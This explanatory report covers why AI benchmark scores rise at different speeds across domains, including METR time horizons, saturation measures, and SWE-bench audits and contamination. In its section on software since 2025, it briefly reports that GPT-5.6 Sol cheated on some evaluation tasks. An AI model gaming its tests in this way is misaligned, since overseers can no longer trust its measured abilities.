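# Unequal speeds of AI benchmark progress across capability domains

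## What it means for one domain to advance faster than another

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence mainly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks let them compare AI systems with one another and with those of earlier years. Scores have risen on almost every kind of test, but at very different speeds. After 2024, they rose fastest in coding and mathematics, while visual perception and robotics lagged.

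In July 2025, a version of Google's Gemini model scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, which was enough for gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points the year before, enough for silver. Eight months after the gold, the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks read 50.6% of them correctly, compared with 90.1% for people, according to *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index. Researchers call this kind of unevenness, relative to what people can do, jaggedness.

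Measured in percentage points, clock reading advanced faster than mathematics, although the two results may seem to show the opposite. The mathematics score rose from 28 to 35 points out of 42, a gain of about 17 percentage points in a year. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the best clock-reading score was 13.3% when the test appeared in September 2025. That score rose by 37 percentage points in six months. Whether this comparison means much depends on how "faster" is defined and how hard each test was to begin with.

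### The basic terms

A domain, such as coding or visual perception, is a group of tasks that seem to draw on similar abilities. Some benchmarks cover more than one domain. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025), for example, contains 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of subjects. Many are mathematical and some include images, so a score on the exam does not measure ability in any single domain.

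A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given date. The record in a domain is the best score any frontier model has reached, and different models can hold the records in different domains. For example, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* placed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first in mathematics but behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. A chart of AI progress across domains may therefore combine scores from several models, with no single model matching all of them.

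The human baseline is the score or completion time of a specified group of people on the same tasks, and it depends a good deal on the group. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the 81.2% baseline comes from experts in the subject. The first baseline for the clock test came from five people.

A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates the models. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. Even a much better model could score at most two points higher.

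*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical noise expected in that gap. If the result is *R*, the saturation index is exp(−*R*²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to the noise and close to 0 when it is large. Saturation also requires high scores. The paper classes five models clustered at 40% as stagnation, since a new training method may still separate them. It found saturation in 29 of 60 text benchmarks, but that count depends on the choice to treat a large test as if it were much smaller. With a best score of 95% and a fifth-best of 93% on 2,500 questions, the formula gives an index of about 0.84, whereas counting every question at full weight would bring it almost to zero. The ranking of benchmarks from most to least saturated is less sensitive to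 this choice than the count is.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can raise a score without any gain in ability. In 2025, critics suspected Meta of training its Llama 4 model on test material, but the company disputed this.

Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. The harness is the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions during a test. A better harness can raise a score even when the model stays the same, so careful testers hold the harness fixed. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of questions about scientific images, runs every model three times in one open-source harness, with the same tools for running code and inspecting pictures.

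Explanations of why domains advance at different speeds often involve two stages of training. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, a model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data, and it acquires much of its factual knowledge this way.

In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to a reward. When the reward depends on an automatic check of the answer, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Google DeepMind gave its olympiad model additional reinforcement learning using problem-solving and theorem-proving data.

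### Points, errors and odds

Suppose that in one year the best score rises from 10% to 40% in domain A and from 80% to 95% in domain B. A advanced twice as fast in percentage points, gaining 30 to B's 15. But B advanced much faster in the share of errors removed, because its error rate fell by three quarters, from 20% to 5%, while A's fell by a third, from 90% to 60%.

Progress can also be measured in odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one, which treats the two ends of the scale alike. A went from one right answer per nine wrong to two per three wrong, a sixfold improvement. B went from four right answers per wrong one to nineteen, a 4.75-fold improvement. A again improved more, though not by much. Statistical scales that combine many benchmarks usually start from odds.

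Real scores show the same problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of benchmark results, has scores for OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, and for GPT-5, released eleven months later. The score rose from 62% to 85% on GPQA Diamond, which tests science, and from 2% to 25% on FrontierMath. Both gains are 23 points. Yet GPT-5 made about 60% fewer errors on the science questions and only 23% fewer on the mathematics. Measured by the odds of a correct answer, mathematics improved more, by a factor of 16 compared with 3.5 for science. The factor of 16 is uncertain, because a few questions can change the odds greatly when a score is close to zero. A second run of o1-mini in the same database scored 1% on FrontierMath, and starting from that score would double the factor.

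Whether to compare points or errors depends on the purpose. A firm that checks every output cares about errors, since its staff in domain B would go from correcting one answer in five to correcting one in twenty. Someone who wants to know how many more tasks models can now do will look at points. Error rates are less reliable near the top of the scale, because benchmarks contain mistakes. A review that Stanford HAI cites found invalid questions in all nine widely used benchmarks it examined. If 3% of the answer keys in domain B were wrong, a perfect model would score 97%, and the real error rate would have fallen from 17% to 2%. That is a factor of more than eight, compared with a factor of four in the raw scores.

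A claim that coding "improved faster" than perception is incomplete without a measure and a time period. It is safest when it holds whether progress is measured in points, errors or odds.

### Level, rate and lag

People use "ahead" to mean three different things. The first is level, or how well the best models perform in a domain now, preferably measured against a human baseline. The second is rate, or how quickly that level is changing. The third is lag, or how long ago the leading domain was at the level the trailing domain has reached today.

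Clock reading shows that the level of performance in a domain can be low while the rate of improvement is high. By September 2026, the best model read 66.7% of clock faces correctly, compared with 90.7% for people, according to Illingworth. That was still low for a skill children learn at school, but the best score had risen 53 points in a year.

Lag is the hardest of the three to pin down, because measuring it requires a threshold that means the same thing in both domains. Raw percentages don't provide one, since earning two thirds of the olympiad marks is not equivalent to reading two thirds of a set of clock faces. Google DeepMind's systems earned 28 points at the 2024 olympiad, which is 66.7% of the total. Using that percentage as the threshold would put clock reading 26 months behind olympiad mathematics, but the figure would be meaningless.

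The human baseline is a better reference point. OpenAI's o3 passed the expert baseline on GPQA Diamond in late 2024, while no model had passed the human baseline on clock reading by September 2026. By this measure, clock reading trails graduate-level science questions by at least 21 months. The comparison is still loose, because subject experts set the GPQA baseline and ordinary clock readers set the other. Another possible reference point is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

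The gap in level between two domains can widen even when both advance at the same rate. If models can handle eight-hour tasks in one domain and two-hour tasks in another, and both figures double every six months, then a year later they stand at 32 hours and eight hours. The weaker domain is still one year behind, as it was at the start, but the gap has grown from six hours to 24, and a reader of the chart might conclude that it was falling further behind. Conversely, a domain may be years behind but catching up quickly, which a test score from a single date would not show.

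### Why a low score does not prove slow progress

Test makers choose how hard a benchmark is. A test that every model passes is of no use to them, so many look for questions that current models get wrong, and some make this a rule. Phan and colleagues tried each question submitted for Humanity's Last Exam on leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. This rule made a high launch score very unlikely, and the best was 8.3%, by OpenAI's o1, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*.

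Filtering out easy test items can sharply lower scores by itself. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this effect on language models of that period in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. One of their tasks was MNLI, in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Most of their 18 models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After they used a strong model to find and remove the easy items, no model scored above 45%, on a task where guessing yields about 33%. Neither the models nor the task had changed, but someone who saw only the second set of scores would have concluded that AI could barely do the task.

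The items left after filtering also included a disproportionate number on which human annotators disagreed, so some of the "failures" may have been fair answers to contentious questions. Filtering also made the ranking of the models unstable and lowered scores most for models that shared a base with the model used to filter.

This last finding applies to rates of progress as well as levels. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding? (2021)* argues that collecting examples current models fail on is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark, partly because a model can score higher on such a test by making different errors rather than fewer. A new model no better than its predecessors would score higher because the questions weren't screened against it. Filtering therefore lowers the starting score and can exaggerate the first rise. The exaggeration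 is probably modest for Humanity's Last Exam. In experiments by Phang and colleagues, filtering against one strong model lowered the scores of nearly all the others, which suggests that most of the difficulty was shared. The record on the exam also reached 48.4% by February 2026, too large a rise for selection alone to explain. Still, a score that starts very low and rises quickly is poor evidence that AI was ever especially weak in that subject.

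Published examples of failure call for the same caution, because they show that a weakness exists but not how common it is or whether it was worse a year earlier. In October 2026, the AI company Elorian announced a benchmark of everyday visual judgement. One sample question was whether two more white books would fit on a photographed shelf. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) reports that three leading models got it wrong on all three attempts.

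Selection also occurs when developers stop publishing scores on tests that have become too easy for their models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models (2026)* notes that the makers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 gave no results for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which earlier models had scored above 90%, but adds that cost or marketing can also explain an omission. If developers keep dropping a domain's easy tests, the domain will look half-solved every year, however fast models improve in it. The best protection is to track one unchanged benchmark under the same test conditions, and to compare domains only in a common unit.

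Different kinds of evidence support different comparisons. Scores on a single benchmark over time compare a domain with its own past. Estimates of task length put different domains on one scale, the working time a person needs, and statistical models similarly put many benchmarks on a common scale. Government test suites let one examiner track successive models in several fields. Human graders can judge work that has no answer key. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch AI's own work tasks, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees, even though two of them led Epoch's general index of ability. Training experiments can test why one domain advances faster than another, because the experimenter changes the training and measures how scores respond. Data on spending and demand show only where laboratories had reason to seek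 improvement.

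## Task length in nine domains, measured in human time

The time horizon is a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* to rate models on software and research tasks. Four months later, METR tried it on mathematics, science questions, computer use and driving.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

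METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and times their attempts at each task, usually about four per task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. By early 2026 the suite had 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable timings for 29% of them and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

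METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares AI models with skilled people who are new to the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would often finish sooner than the people METR timed.

Next, the model attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

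log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *t* is the task's length in human minutes and *p* is the probability that the model completes it, so the left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The model's ability *α* is its log-odds of success on a one-minute task. The slope *β* is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. The time horizon *h* is the length at which *p* is one half. The log-odds are zero there, so *β* log₂ *h* = *α*, which gives *h* = 2^(*α*/*β*).

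The slope averaged about 0.6 on METR's original suite, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. At that slope, a model with a horizon of 100 minutes would complete about 77% of 25-minute tasks and 23% of 400-minute tasks. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 20 minutes, which is its 80% horizon.

The horizon measures task difficulty by how long people take, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's success rate also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

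### Where the human times came from

METR's July 2025 comparison, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, mostly reuses published scores. It compares nine existing benchmarks with METR's own software suite and records of Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD. Few of these came with proper human timings, so METR had to improvise.

| Test | Content | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| METR's suite | Software and research tasks | Timed attempts; estimates for about 24 of 170 tasks |
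| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real code | OpenAI's estimates for an engineer who knows the code |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | METR researcher Thomas Kwa's rough times on practice problems: 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard |
| MATH | Contest mathematics | Kwa's times on a sample of 28 questions |
| Mock AIME | Harder contest mathematics | A plausible division of the exam's 180 minutes among 15 questions |
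| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | Mean of two experts' times |
| OSWorld | Using a computer from screen images | Length of human demonstrations, adjusted for a 72% success rate |
| WebArena | Using websites | Published records of people doing the tasks |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |
| RLBench | Robot manipulation | Length of demonstrations |
| Tesla FSD | Driving on real roads | Distance between human takeovers, converted to time |

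Two of the rows depend on how fast one researcher, Kwa, solves problems. This is a weak basis for estimating the length of a horizon, but it distorts the growth rate less. If Kwa is twice as fast as a typical solver, every horizon in those rows is half as long as it should be, but the doubling time is unchanged.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found the same pattern in METR's software data. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could distort the growth rate, and the public data don't allow a test of this.

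### A horizon from a single score

The original method requires a record of which tasks a model passed. Most public leaderboards give only an overall percentage, and one number cannot determine both the horizon and the slope. In those cases METR assumed a slope of 0.6, taken from its own suite. The formula then predicts a success rate on each task for any given horizon, and the average of those rates is the predicted score. A longer horizon always gives a higher predicted score, so a computer can adjust the horizon until the predicted score matches the real one. For multiple-choice tests, METR added an allowance for lucky guesses.

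The estimated horizon can depend heavily on the assumed slope. Suppose a benchmark has three tasks, which take people 10, 40 and 160 minutes. A model that scores 50% has a horizon of 40 minutes whatever the slope is. A model that scores 90% has a horizon of about 13 hours if the slope is 0.6, but less than five hours if the slope is 1.2. Both estimates are well beyond the length of the longest task.

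On LiveCodeBench, where the true slope is much steeper than 0.6, the single-score method turned the high score of OpenAI's o4-mini into a far longer horizon than the task-level data supported. On METR's suite, where the slope of 0.6 came from, the single-score method usually agreed with the full method to within 25%. It is therefore most reliable for scores near the middle of the range and for benchmarks that resemble METR's. The researchers could avoid it on LiveCodeBench because they had results for separate difficulty levels, but they had no such breakdown for OSWorld.

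### Ratios and delays

In the 2025 results, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, contest mathematics and science questions, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate.

To close a 50-fold gap with the cluster, computer use would need about 5.6 doublings (2^5.6 ≈ 50). At four months per doubling, that would take about 23 months, which matches METR's description of computer use as roughly two years behind. It would take 11 months if the doubling time were two months, and nearly three years if it were six.

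When two domains have the same doubling time, this delay stays constant, as with the eight-hour and two-hour tasks earlier, and so does the ratio between their horizons. After a year of doubling every four months, horizons of 100 minutes and two minutes become 800 minutes and 16 minutes, still 50-fold and 23 months apart. Even so, someone who wanted to hand over a half-hour computer task would have noticed a great improvement.

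Growth rates differed a good deal elsewhere. The horizon on Mock AIME doubled about every three months, which multiplies it by 16 in a year. The horizon of Tesla's system doubled about every 20 months, or 0.6 times a year, which multiplies it by only 1.5 in a year. At those rates, the ratio between the two grows more than tenfold every year, and driving falls another ten months behind the mathematics trend. A domain that is 50-fold behind and doubles every 20 months needs more than nine years to reach the leader's current level.

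METR calculated the driving figure differently. Volunteers and tracking apps recorded how far Tesla cars travelled between disengagements, when the human driver takes over. METR converted distance to time by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, and counted an hour without a disengagement as success on an hour-long task. If disengagements occur at a constant rate, with an average of *k* minutes between them, the chance of driving *t* minutes without one is e^(−*t*/*k*). That chance falls to one half at *t* = *k* ln 2, or about 0.69*k*, so a car that averages an hour between disengagements has a horizon of about 42 minutes.

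Tesla owners may turn the system on mainly where they expect it to work well, which would lengthen the measured horizon. METR thinks the larger problem is that the robotaxi company Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but didn't publish the necessary data. The 20-month doubling time is therefore decent evidence that driving improved slowly in Tesla's consumer product, but much weaker evidence about the best driving systems.

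The computer-use result also has a narrow basis, because OSWorld was the only benchmark of its kind in the study. The OSWorld paper reported inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of 550 failures examined, so poor mouse control might explain much of the gap, and better tools could close it quickly. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where models can read a page's underlying structure instead of its image. METR had too few short-horizon domains to say whether they tend to catch up or stagnate. Later scores on computer-use benchmarks are a better guide to that than the 2025 trend line.

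None of the domains showed clearly slower-than-exponential growth, which may partly reflect the choice of domains. Benchmarks are cheap to run and score, which also makes it easy to train models on similar tasks, and researchers may prefer to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. The data include almost nothing on management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

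### When longer tasks are not harder

A time horizon is meaningful only if models fail more often as tasks get longer. METR therefore left a benchmark out of its main comparison if most models had a slope below 0.25, meaning that doubling the task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

Video-MME failed this test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If one minute and 45 minutes are typical lengths for the two groups, the slope is only about 0.14. Extending the trend would put the horizon beyond 1,000 minutes, which is longer than anyone had tested and a poor description of what the model could do.

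Because long videos might contain a lot of irrelevant footage, METR looked at the length of the relevant footage in CG-Bench, a set of 3,000 video questions with notes on which segments matter for each answer. GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell by less than one percentage point for each doubling of the relevant footage, a change too small to distinguish from zero. This is probably because a question about a long film needs no more steps of reasoning than one about a short clip. Similarly, METR counts a thousand one-hour software problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up.

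Price was no better as a measure of difficulty. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, each with the fee a client paid. The fee had no significant relation to whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded, although the jobs resemble the software tasks whose difficulty human time measures well.

On GPQA Diamond, the relation between time and difficulty disappeared as models improved. GPT-4 Turbo did worse on questions that took experts longer, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got most of the questions right, did about equally well on long and short ones. Errors in the answer key might explain this, since they would make a strong model lose points on long and short questions alike. Whatever the cause, a time horizon for science questions becomes unreliable as the leading models approach the maximum score.

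### Whether the method produces the exponential

Steady exponential growth in every domain may look suspicious because the formula for the horizon, 2 raised to the power *α*/*β*, seems to favor it. If a model's ability *α* rises by the same amount each year and the slope *β* stays constant, the linear improvement in log-odds becomes exponential growth in hours. METR's cross-domain trend lines also include only models that beat every earlier horizon, so the lines could flatten but never fall.

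Nguyen and Fithian reply that the fit does not use release dates. The method estimates each model's horizon from its successes and failures, and the dates are used only to plot the results. The formula does not require *α* to rise steadily, or to rise at all. If progress had stalled in 2024, the same method would have shown a flat line. METR also compared an exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola on software data up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than either.

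That addresses the objection that the growth is an artefact, but it doesn't settle whether every doubling represents the same amount of progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do. Without such units, statements about acceleration or slowdown partly reflect the choice of measure.

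Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's software data without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty for AI was almost flat across tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, and close to linear elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

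If computer-use tasks had the same flat stretch, the 2025 gap would be smaller than it looked, because 3.9 of the 5.6 doublings between two minutes and 100 minutes fall in the easy range. This is only a possibility, since nobody has shown that computer use follows the software pattern, but it is a good reason to put little weight on small differences in doubling time between domains. A difference as large as three months versus 20 months is much harder to dismiss.

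### Software since 2025

The 2025 figures are no longer current, and only the software trend has had regular updates. For other domains, METR still cites the July 2025 study, though there is separate work on a time horizon for cybersecurity.

Kwa and colleagues found that the software horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. The faster rate continued after that. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

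The larger suite that METR (2026) released in January had relatively few tasks beyond the latest models. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and in May METR began warning that estimates above that length were unreliable.

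In June, cheating made time horizons even harder to measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives three results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these results robust.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on November 20. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is again a tenfold increase per year, so the predicted slowdown had not arrived.

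The new suite contains much longer tasks, but most of their human times are estimates. A rough comparison with the 2025 study gives a slightly slower rate. Growth from 100 minutes in March 2025 to a 40-hour week in November 2026 is 4.6 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.4 months. Since the two suites differ and "about a week" is a round figure, the safest reading is a doubling time of around four months.

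Even within software, the benchmark horizon may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared it with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer. At 3.6 months per doubling, real work lags the benchmark by about a year and a half. The gap between tidy and untidy technical work appears nearly as wide as the one METR found between software and computer use in 2025.

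Naam's ratios are less certain than they look, partly because the benchmark horizons are converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single ability scale, rather than measured directly. Real assignments can also include some that nobody could complete, whereas benchmark tasks normally have a known solution. But the direction of the gap is well supported, since OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. In 2025, METR left open whether AI performance on real work trails benchmark performance by a constant factor or also improves more slowly. Naam's comparison suggests slower improvement, because the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much less between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied.

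## Coding benchmarks, from single functions to whole programs

The software time horizon combines many kinds of programming into one figure. Individual coding benchmarks give a longer and more detailed record, because researchers have replaced them with harder ones several times since 2021, when the usual task was to write a single short function. By 2026 the hardest tests required a model to rebuild a program of many thousands of lines.

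### Functions and contest problems

OpenAI introduced HumanEval in July 2021. Each of its 164 problems gives a Python function's name, its inputs and a short description in English, and the model writes the rest. One problem requires a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A program grades the answer by running the function on prepared inputs and comparing the outputs with the correct ones.

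A model may get a function right on one attempt and wrong on the next, so scores state how many attempts it had. If *c* of *n* attempts pass, the estimated chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. With three passes in ten attempts, pass@1 is 30% and pass@2 is 53%. Codex, OpenAI's coding model at the time, solved 28.8% of the problems in one attempt and about 70% when it had 100. The second figure flatters the model, since a programmer without the tests would have to find the good answer among the 100. Later benchmarks mostly report single attempts. By June 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 92% that way, which left HumanEval little room to separate newer models.

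Contest problems are harder because the solver must devise an algorithm, and the program must run within time and memory limits. Judges test it on hidden inputs. In February 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode placed near the middle of the field in contests on the website Codeforces. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams. The best human team solved 11. Organisers write new problems for each final, so no model could have memorised the answers. That makes contests some of the cleanest evidence of progress in coding, though only for short programs with exact specifications.

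### How a test grades a repair

SWE-bench, which appeared in October 2023, instead takes its 2,294 problems from 12 existing open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives an issue (a user's report of a fault or missing feature) and the project's code as it stood before the repair. It must then produce a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.

One issue concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django's login function looked up a user in the database even when nobody had supplied a username. The human repair adds two lines that stop the function early:

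```python
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

A simplified test for this repair could read:

```python
with self.assertNumQueries(0):
    authenticate(username=None, password="secret")
```

The test passes only if the login attempt causes no database queries. It fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code. A second group of tests, called regression tests, passes both before and after the repair. These would catch a patch that stopped the database query by breaking ordinary logins. The model has no access to either group, and its patch counts as a success only if every test passes.

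Running the tests takes minutes and needs no human judge, and developers can use the same kind of check as a reward in training. But programmers wrote the tests to confirm one particular repair, so another valid repair may fail them.

The first scores were very low, with Anthropic's Claude 2 resolving about 2% of the issues in 2023. Some of the failures were due to flaws in the benchmark, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three reviewing each one. It kept 500 that seemed fair and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, with the best harness available, solved 33% of them.

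### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Progress on Verified then seemed to stall, with the record rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. That month, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the cause was the models' limits or flaws in the tests. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

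The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a detail missing from the issue. In one problem, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so an otherwise correct patch fails if it has no function with that exact name. In another 18.8% of problems, the tests covered work not mentioned in the issue. For example, one issue describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a fix for three faults.

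These percentages apply only to problems chosen because a strong model struggled with them. They amount to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass any of those, the highest possible score would be about 84%, so a record stuck at 81% seemed close to the limit.

The audit also looked for contamination. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, and a judge model rated how much their answers revealed. GPT-5 had been given the human repair and could have leaked hints, so a second judge checked the strongest cases. All three models could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number.

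Memory of this kind can help a model pass an unfair test. While working on another Django problem, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added the `edit_only` parameter around version 4.1. The hidden tests required that parameter, though the issue did not explicitly ask for it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro.

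### How models reached 97%

Models later exceeded the apparent ceiling. On 1 September 2026, the testing company Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified, with nine other models at 92% or higher. Vals AI has since retired the benchmark as saturated. Opus 5 failed 15 of the 500 problems. Even if all 15 were among the 82 that OpenAI found flawed, it passed the other 67, whose tests were supposed to be extremely difficult or impossible to satisfy.

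Memorised answers are an obvious explanation. A model that has memorised the human repair has also memorised the names that the hidden tests require, so memorisation helps most where the tests are least fair. The results by difficulty also fit this explanation. In Vals AI's runs, GPT-5 solved 84% of the problems that take people less than 15 minutes and 26% of those that take one to four hours. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97% of the short ones and all 45 that take more than an hour. Models normally solve fewer problems as tasks get longer, but a memorised repair is nearly as easy to reproduce for a long task as for a short one. However, 45 problems is a small sample, and a sufficiently skilled model would also do about as well on long tasks as on short ones.

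Memorization can't easily explain the whole rise in scores, because models had already memorized some of the benchmark's repairs when scores were lower. The three models that OpenAI found reciting repairs scored between 75% and 76.4% on Vals AI's test. (OpenAI tested versions without extended reasoning, so they don't exactly match the ones Vals AI scored.) For memorization to explain the next 20 points, newer models would need to have memorized far more of the benchmark than those three had. That is possible, particularly if developers trained them on the same 12 projects, but nobody has shown it.

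The word "impossible" may also have been too strong. OpenAI chose problems that o3 did not consistently solve, which can include problems it sometimes solved. A good programmer can often guess a missing function's name from the surrounding code, and OpenAI acknowledged that some models might guess `get_annotation`.

Changes of harness explain little of the rise in scores within Vals AI's table, because Vals AI ran nearly every model in the same minimal harness, with a command line as the only tool. GPT-5 scored 69.0% in that harness. GPT-5.5 scored six points higher in it than in OpenAI's own Codex software. Comparisons between testers are less reliable. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that an upgrade to Epoch's harness and test settings in February 2026 raised scores significantly. Epoch also deletes each project's later history so that models can't look up the human fix. Vals AI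 does not say whether it does the same.

The 97% score is best read as a mixture of skill, memory and good guesses in unknown proportions. It doesn't mean that Opus 5 can repair 97% of faults in unfamiliar software. Separating skill from memory requires testing the models on code they have not seen.

### SWE-bench Pro and unfamiliar code

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. The tasks include bug fixes, new features, security updates and user interface changes. According to Scale AI's paper *SWE-Bench Pro*, the average solution changes 107 lines across four files. Models that scored over 70% on Verified scored far lower on Pro, with GPT-5 at 23.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 at 23.1%.

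Fourteen months later the record was 93.0%. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro*, which collects developers' published figures, takes that score from Anthropic's own report on Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026. It also lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 89.9% in October and Fable 5.1 at 81.2%. OpenAI's last entry is GPT-5.6, at 64.6% in July. The launch table for GPT-6 Astra in September has no SWE-bench row.

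Part of this rise comes from how the developers ran the test. The 23.3% was Scale AI's own result in a standard harness, while the 93.0% is Anthropic's, in a harness it does not name. Morph's *Claude benchmarks* estimates that developers' own runs score 15 to 30 points higher than Scale AI's. Subtracting 30 points would still leave a rise of about 40. Scale AI's later runs also show a large rise, with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scoring 61.5% in a different standard harness. Developers' results can also be reproduced independently. The Center for AI Safety did this with OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.4 while validating its own test set-up, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

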